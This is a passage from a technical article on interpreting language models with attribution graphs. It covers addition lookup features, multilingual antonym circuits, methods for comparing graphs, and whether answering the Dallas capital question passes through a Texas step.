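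The features in the middle row are lookup features, which work like entries in a memorized addition table. The model didn't mention them when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got 95. It replied that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But their graph for the answer 95 in that conversation had the same kinds of features as the graph for the shorter prompt.

### Why the model needs lookup features

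It might seem simpler for one feature to take in both numbers and respond to their sum. Ameisen and colleagues show that no feature can do this in one step, because its input is a sum of separate contributions. If the first number $x$ contributes $u(x)$ and the second number $y$ contributes $v(y)$, the input is

$$h(x, y) = u(x) + v(y)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But the inputs for these two problems have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4:

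$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

Both sides equal $u(1) + u(2) + v(3) + v(4)$. Suppose the feature's threshold is 10 and the inputs on the left are 11 and 12. The inputs on the right also add up to 23, so at least one of them is above 10. The feature would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

The argument assumes that each number contributes the same amount whatever the other number is. This is only approximately true of the original model, where attention and normalization can change from one problem to the next.

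A lookup feature avoids the difficulty because it only has to recognize one combination. Suppose a 6 at the end of the first number adds 3 to the feature's input, a 9 at the end of the second adds another 3, and the threshold is 4. The feature is then active only when both digits are present. A later feature for sums ending in 5 can take input from this lookup feature and from others, such as one for 7 and 8.

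Ameisen and colleagues found this pattern by looking at the connection weights between features, which are the same for every prompt, instead of the links in one graph. These weights can be misleading because two features may have a strong connection but never be active together. For instance, many of the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature led to features with no clear relation to games. For addition, they kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99, and most of the remaining connections made sense.

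### Finding where the numbers meet

A common connection must be linked directly to each starting node, so the answer depends on which nodes the reader starts from. The last-digit path from 59 goes through the "add a number ending in 9" feature before it reaches the lookup feature. A reader who compares only the direct outputs of the two number tokens could therefore miss the lookup feature. Searching forward from both tokens and keeping the nodes that both searches reach will find it, but will also find the sum features and the output, which come after the two paths join.

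In a graph this dense, the reader also has to consider how strong the links are. The smaller of a feature's inputs from the two numbers is a better measure of how much it combines them than the total. Ranking by the total would put a feature that gets 5 from one number and 0.1 from the other above a feature that gets 2 from each, although the first feature hardly combines them.

### Suppressing a digit

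Ameisen and colleagues tested the routes by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal activity. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number weakened the whole last-digit route and left the size route mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the size route and did not affect the last-digit route.

The effects on the answer were less tidy. With the "ends in 6" features suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, and with the "ends in 9" features suppressed, it answered 91. The first answer would fit the model adding the remaining 9 to itself to get a sum ending in 8, but by the same reasoning the second answer should have been 92, from adding 6 to itself. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns.

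Even the answer of 98 isn't fully explained, since 88 is closer to 92. Ameisen and colleagues think other signals about size preserved the tens digit. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the model handles last digits and size separately, but weak evidence about what it does with a missing digit.

### Does a shared feature need both inputs?

A feature that both numbers feed may not need both to be active, even though the two links suggest that it combines them. Suppose it gets 3 from each number. With a threshold of 4, it needs both inputs, but with a threshold of 2, either one keeps it active at half the strength. The graph has the same two links of 3 in both cases.

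The usual intervention, setting one source to the negative of its normal activity, doesn't distinguish these cases either. It changes the source's link from 3 to −3, so the total falls to 0 and the feature switches off whether its threshold is 2 or 4. Setting the source to zero does distinguish them, because it leaves a total of 3, which is enough for a threshold of 2 but not for a threshold of 4.

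Researchers have a better test for addition because they can run every problem, which is possible for few other tasks. Ameisen and colleagues plot each feature's activity on a square grid with one cell for each of the 10,000 pairs of numbers. A feature that requires a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 would be active in 100 evenly spaced cells. If either condition were enough, the feature would be active in 1,900 cells, which would form stripes.

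Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) offer a more general test in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They call a node with several inputs an AND gate if it needs all of them, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an ADDER gate if each adds to the effect. They then run the normal prompt with one input replaced by its value from an altered prompt, and run the altered prompt with one input restored to its normal value.

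| Gate | Replace one input in the normal run | Restore one input in the altered run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Large effect | Little effect |
| OR | Little effect | Large effect |
| ADDER | Some effect | Some effect |

Most methods for finding circuits make only the first kind of change, so they tend to miss inputs that can substitute for one another.

Chen and colleagues ran their test on GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". After sorting the links into gates, they removed one or two links into the same node. For AND gates, removing two links did about as much damage as removing one, while for ADDER gates it did much more. For OR gates, removing one link did little damage. The results for single links were partly guaranteed, because the researchers had used similar changes to sort the links. The sorting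 also works properly only if the two kinds of change select about the same number of links.

In the circuits the study examined, the inputs of AND gates usually did different jobs, while the inputs of OR gates nearly always did the same job. This could help someone reading an attribution graph decide what to test first. Two features for "Michael Jordan" that feed the same node may be interchangeable, but a feature for a 6 and a feature for a 9 probably aren't. The study's nodes were attention heads and whole MLPs, so the pattern may not hold for features.

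### The same addition in a journal citation

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active on text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues give the example of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year, 1995. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36. The graph contains five features from the simple addition graphs, along with features for when the journal began. When the researchers replaced the lookup feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

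To notice that these features recur, the reader has to compare two graphs. This means intersecting the graphs themselves rather than the neighbours of chosen nodes. It is one of the high-level tasks that Lee and colleagues left outside their main list, and they don't break it into steps.

### Antonyms in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues compared the graphs for three prompts that ask for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They wanted to know whether the model uses the same features in each language. The simplified diagrams are very similar. Each has features for smallness, for antonyms and for saying "large" that respond in many languages, and separate features that track the prompt's language.

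The groups labelled as multilingual contain 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Intersecting the pruned graphs would therefore miss half of the features that were active on all three prompts.

Pruning each graph separately can easily have this effect. If each of the 20 features had an independent 80 percent chance of surviving in each graph, about 10 would survive in all three. The missing features may also have had less influence in some languages, so the count of 10 can still be useful as a measure of how many features matter to the answer every time.

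Graphs that share features can still differ in their links. The multilingual "say large" features often have stronger direct links to the English word than to words in other languages. English also has an unusual indirect route, in which features for an English opening quotation mark suppress features that would otherwise lower the score of "large". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that English acts as a default, which a list of the shared features would not show.

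### Swapping one part of the problem

Moving features from one prompt to another is a stronger test of whether they have the same function in each language. Lindsey and colleagues replaced three parts of the problem, one at a time.

| Part | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym features with synonym features | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | "Small" features with "hot" features | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
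| Language | Features for one language with those for another | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The synonym and "hot" features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese, which is better evidence of a shared role than their presence in all three graphs. However, the synonym features needed unnaturally high activity. Lindsey and colleagues set them to six times their level on the original synonym prompt, though about four times was enough to change the answer in every language.

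The antonym features help turn "small" into "large" mainly by changing where the model attends. These graphs can't show that step, and the researchers drew the connection as a dotted line. A reader could find the antonym features in all three graphs without being able to trace what they do.

To see whether other text gives similar results, Lindsey and colleagues recorded which features were active anywhere in a set of paragraphs and their translations. For each pair of languages and each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If 400 features were active in English and 600 in French, with 200 in common, the overlap would be 200 out of 800, or 25 percent. As a baseline, they compared unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, because some features are active on almost any text.

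Overlap was highest in the middle layers, while features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than the smaller research model, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. This measure doesn't account for how active each feature was or what it was linked to, so it shows that the model represents translations similarly but doesn't show that it processes them through the same circuit.

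*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also reports shared circuits for equivalent questions in different languages. That study changed the output language through a few features in the final layers, while Lindsey and colleagues used features in the first few layers. The results are compatible, since early features could detect the language and late ones could produce the word.

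### Matching nodes between graphs

All these comparisons require the reader to recognize the same node in different graphs. This is usually easy in food webs, because "rabbit" refers to the same species in both. In an attribution graph, a node is a feature at a token position, and translations rarely have matching positions, so the reader has to ignore position and match features by layer and index. This works only if both graphs use the same transcoder, since a different transcoder learns different features.

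Even with one transcoder, matching individual features can be too strict. No feature was active on all twelve of the "during" prompts described earlier, although the model output "during" every time. A reader could match named groups of features instead, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that different members of a group may be active on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell how far a mechanism generalizes.

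Researchers can also count how often a feature recurs instead of requiring it in every graph. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) does this for graphs that trace how a model represents a concept such as toxicity. Across 100 prompts per concept, the graphs differed at the periphery, but the features that best predicted the strength of the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This suggests a common core, though a random feature is a weak baseline. If a random feature appeared in 2 percent of the graphs, even a feature 21 times as common would be missing from more than half.

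### Tools for comparing graphs

*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) avoids the problem of matching positions by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the model. In their main example, Friedman and Song edit Gemma 2 2B so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then compare the graphs from before and after the edit. They use the same transcoder for both graphs, and their viewer is based on Anthropic's.

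A plain list of differences was almost useless. Across 500 edits, 94.4 percent of the nodes in the post-edit graph counted as new, and 27.2 percent of the nodes in the pre-edit graph counted as lost. Friedman and Song therefore measured how much features changed on control prompts about unedited facts, and kept only nodes that changed by more than nearly all of those amounts. This reduced the shares to 14.0 percent new and 3.2 percent lost. In the Eiffel Tower example, the top new features included ones for Rome and Roman mythology, and the lost features included ones for the Louvre and the French Revolution.

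They then tested the selected features in the unedited model, using 24 edits. Without the control-prompt filter, amplifying the top 5 percent of the new features raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by influence alone. Suppressing the lost features lowered the old answer's score by 42.4, about as much as suppressing the most influential features (41.3). Comparing graphs therefore helped to find the features that supported the new answer, but a single graph would have worked about as well for finding those that had supported the old one.

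The edit also made the transcoder less reliable. The replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the changed fact, but barely changed on the control prompts. Some features may therefore seem to appear or disappear because the transcoder fits the edited model less well.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe the *CircuitKIT* library in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It can show two or more circuits side by side, with heatmaps of how much they overlap and tables of how closely their importance scores agree. The nodes in these circuits are parts of the model itself, such as attention heads and neurons, so each node represents the same part in every circuit from that model.

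In the library's own tests, Seth and colleagues repeated one search method with different random seeds on two tasks in six models. Circuits for the same task and model overlapped by 0.80 to 0.92 on average, where 1 means identical. An overlap of 0.85 between circuits for two different tasks could therefore be as high as that method allows.

Low overlap is harder to interpret, because two circuits can differ due to the search method even when the model and the task are the same. On the task with Mary and John, one method found a circuit that almost fully reproduced GPT-2's behaviour, yet its 15 most important parts included none of the 15 attention heads known from earlier research.

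These evaluations measure the methods rather than how well people read the displays. The closest evidence about readers is still Alper and others' result, which favoured matrices for comparing brain graphs. A matrix of brain regions can keep the same rows for both graphs, but for attribution graphs a program would first have to align the rows by feature and leave visible gaps where a feature is missing. It should also mark whether the missing feature was inactive or pruned, since the antonym graphs show how much that difference can matter.

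## Whether the answer passes through an intermediate step: the Dallas graph

Some questions seem to depend on a fact that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. If it does work out the state first, the graph should have a node for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin".

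### Two steps and a shortcut

The simplified diagram has a node for the intermediate step, Texas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features both promote "Austin". A shortcut also connects Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model both reasons in two steps and uses the shortcut.

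The researchers then suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals.

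This is good evidence that the model handles the place and the type of answer separately. It provides little evidence about the shortcut, because both routes start at Dallas and suppressing Dallas weakens both.

As in the earlier intervention experiments, some direct effects were almost certain to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues explain that later effects can differ from the graph because missing mechanisms may outweigh a direct effect, or because a chain of several links may not exist in the original model. The second possibility matters here because the Dallas → Texas → Austin chain has several links. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

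### Why the shortest path is the wrong one

Whether the answer passes through Texas sounds like a connectivity task, since it concerns how two nodes are joined. The most familiar connectivity task is finding the shortest path. Suppose a simplified graph has these scaled weights:

| Target | Scaled incoming links |
|---|---|
| Texas | 0.8 from Dallas, 0.2 from "state" |
| Austin | 0.5 from Texas, 0.3 from "capital", 0.2 from Dallas |

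The shortest path from Dallas to Austin is the direct link, which skips the intermediate step, Texas. This happens whenever a graph has a shortcut, however weak. The experiments on shortest paths asked people for the path with the fewest links, so a correct answer here would leave out Texas.

Looking for the strongest path is better. The path through Texas has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the direct link. A program can find the strongest path with a standard shortest-path method by giving each link of weight $w$ a length of $-\ln w$, because the path with the smallest total length then has the largest product of weights. The path through Texas has a length of 0.92, and the direct link 1.61.

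However, which path is strongest depends on how many features share a role. In the Dallas graph that Hanna and colleagues published for Gemma 2 2B, the Texas group has six features at the word "Dallas", spread over layers 4 to 20. Suppose the example had five Texas features, each getting 0.8 of its input from Dallas and supplying 0.1 of Austin's input. Each path through Texas would have a strength of 0.08, so the direct link would be the strongest path, even though the five paths together would have a strength of 0.4.

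An articulation point is a closer match, because the question is whether the answer depends on Texas. If every directed path from Dallas to Austin went through Texas, removing Texas would cut Dallas off from the answer. The shortcut bypasses Texas, so Dallas would stay connected to Austin. Hardly any feature in a full attribution graph would pass this test, because the graph is so densely linked.

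Simplifying the graph can make a feature look like a necessary intermediate step when it isn't. If an author leaves a weak path that bypasses Texas out of a diagram, Texas will look like a step that every path must go through.

### How much of the effect goes through Texas

Some routes from Dallas to Austin bypass Texas, so the useful question is how much of Dallas's effect on Austin passes through Texas. Statisticians call an effect that passes through an intermediate step mediation. In the example, Dallas has an influence of 0.6 on Austin, and two thirds of that goes through Texas.

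A program can calculate this share by deleting the Texas features and adding up the paths that remain. It shouldn't rescale the remaining links, because Austin's inputs from "capital" and Dallas would then rise from 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, and the shortcut would look twice as strong as it was.

Influence can also give a misleading share because it ignores signs. Suppose Dallas raises the score of "Austin" by 4 through Texas and lowers it by 1 through the shortcut. In absolute values, the route through Texas accounts for 4 of a total of 5, or 80 percent. But the net effect is a rise of 3, so that route accounts for more than 100 percent of it.

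These figures describe the replacement model. To measure mediation in the original model, a researcher could compare three runs:

| Run | Dallas features | Texas features | Score of "Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Normal | 6 |
| 2 | Off | Free to respond | 0 |
| 3 | Off | Held at their normal activity | 4 |

In this invented example, turning off Dallas lowers the score by 6 points, and holding Texas at its normal activity restores 4 of them, so two thirds of the effect passes through Texas. This result may differ from the graph because features have thresholds. If the Texas features alone were enough to activate "say Austin" fully, holding them at their normal activity might restore nearly all of the score even though the graph contained a substantial shortcut.

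The score that Arora and colleagues used for verb agreement is a related measure. With a chosen group of neurons at its average activity, the share of the model's preference that survives is

$$\frac{m_{\text{without group}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $m$ is the right answer's score minus a wrong answer's, and $m_{\text{none}}$ is that difference when every neuron in the comparison is at its average. If "Austin" scored higher than "Sacramento" by 6 normally, by 2 without the Texas group, and by 0 with all those neurons at their averages, a third of the difference would remain without the Texas group.

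This measures how much the answer depends on Texas, regardless of what activated Texas. It would include the input that Texas gets from the word "state", for instance, whereas the three runs isolate the effect of Dallas.

### Replacing Texas with another place

The best evidence for the intermediate step comes from experiments that keep Dallas in the prompt and change only the model's features for the state. Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the same prompt with "Dallas" changed to "Oakland". It had the same structure, with California in place of Texas and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

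A memorized link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer. Similar swaps with other places also changed the output, but features for places other than US states sometimes needed stronger activation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism the prompt had set up.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the California swap in Gemma 2 2B. In layers 16 to 21, they set the Texas features to −4 times their normal activity and the California features to 10 times theirs. The next-token probabilities changed as follows.

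| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | At most 3.6% | 30.3% |
| San | At most 3.6% | 11.2% |

The swap shows that state features can determine the answer when they are much stronger than usual. It doesn't measure mediation, because the model may rely on those features less without the intervention. The remaining 8.7 percent for "Austin" doesn't measure the shortcut either, because the swap also left the rest of the prompt's features in place.

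"San" is probably the start of a Californian city name such as San Francisco, so its rise suggests that the California features may promote the names of places in the state whatever the question is. Some of the rise in "Sacramento" could come from this effect rather than from the model looking up a capital. A researcher could test this by making the same swap on a prompt whose answer is the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If the model uses the state to answer the question, it should output "Los Angeles".

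### Why counting steps does not settle the question

Path length depends partly on the replacement model, so a researcher cannot reliably tell two-step reasoning from a memorized answer by path length alone, even if two-step reasoning tends to produce longer paths.

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the tokens' influence on the output comes through paths of each length. In the small example graph from earlier sections, paths of two links carry 0.4 of the influence and paths of three links carry 0.6. The average length is therefore

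$$2 \times 0.4 + 3 \times 0.6 = 2.6$$

The earlier averages for the capital-city analogy (2.3 links with cross-layer features and 3.7 with per-layer features) came from the same model and prompt, so they differ only because of the choice of features.

Neither figure is a count of reasoning steps. A path from the token "Dallas" through a Dallas feature, a Texas feature and a "say Austin" feature to the output has four links. The average would also include shortcuts and short paths from words such as "capital", so a graph could have a low average and still contain the Texas step.

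Cross-layer features shorten paths partly by merging repeated features, as they did with the chain of seven Copenhagen features. This saves the reader from grouping them by hand and makes a missing feature less likely to break the path. If each feature independently had a 10 percent chance of being missing from the graph, a chain that needed all seven would be complete 48 percent of the time, while a single feature would be present 90 percent of the time.

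However, merging may hide steps the original model takes, such as the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. This matters little to a reader who only wants to know whether the model connected Copenhagen with Denmark, but it could hide the main part of the answer from someone who wants to know how the model strengthened that connection.

Cross-layer features might also create a shortcut. Suppose the original model derives Texas from Dallas in layer 10 and uses Texas to promote Austin in layer 15. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the output of layer 15, whether or not it follows the same steps. A Dallas feature in layer 5 could therefore learn to supply part of that output directly. The graph would then have a direct link from Dallas to Austin that doesn't exist in the model.

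A per-layer feature could not do this, because it contributes only to the output of its own layer's MLP. Comparing the two kinds of graph for the same prompt would therefore help check the shortcut. Error nodes can also make the two-step route look weaker than it is, by cutting off part of the trace from Texas back to Dallas.

### Two-step recall in other models

Several teams have found the intermediate step in open models, using different kinds of node.

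| Source | Model | Nodes | Change to the intermediate step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Cross-layer features | Replace Texas with another place |
| Hanna and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Cross-layer features | Replace Texas with California |
| Patel and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Per-layer features | Turn the step off or double it |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons | Steer the neurons for the step |

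In their joint post, Lindsey and colleagues describe a graph from Gemma 2 2B for a reworded prompt, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". This graph also has both a route through Texas and shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. Gemma 2 2B is a relatively weak model, so this combination isn't specific to large commercial models. But a second graph about Dallas is little evidence about other cities.

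Patel and colleagues tested more places, using 100 questions about capitals. The intermediate step was a US state in 50 of them and a country in the other 50. Their program found the expected step in 97. When they examined the three failures by hand, they found suitable features in two of the graphs and none in the third. The third graph had been pruned heavily, so the model may still have had features for the step.

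The 97 successes show that features for the right state or country are usually among the most influential in the graph, but not that the answer passed through them, because the program ignores links. The language model that formed the groups was also given the question and the studied model's most likely answers, which it could have used to infer the right place. The count is therefore weaker evidence than if the groups had been formed without that information.

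Patel and colleagues therefore changed the activity of the groups they had found. Turning a group off lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activity raised it. These changes are much milder than the ones in the California swap, so they are better evidence that the model relies on the step at ordinary levels of activity. The results still don't show what share of the city's effect goes through that step.

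The same pattern appeared on questions the model had originally got wrong, so the right state or country can be present in the graph even when the model fails to name the capital. Doubling the activity for that state or country made the right answer more likely, so the model may sometimes have represented it too weakly to get to the capital.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found small sets of the model's own neurons that map a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the output. Because these neurons are not part of a transcoder, the result helps to rule out the possibility that training the transcoder created the intermediate step seen in transcoder graphs. However, they used a simplified version of the model to estimate which neurons mattered, and this simplification could still distort the links between them.
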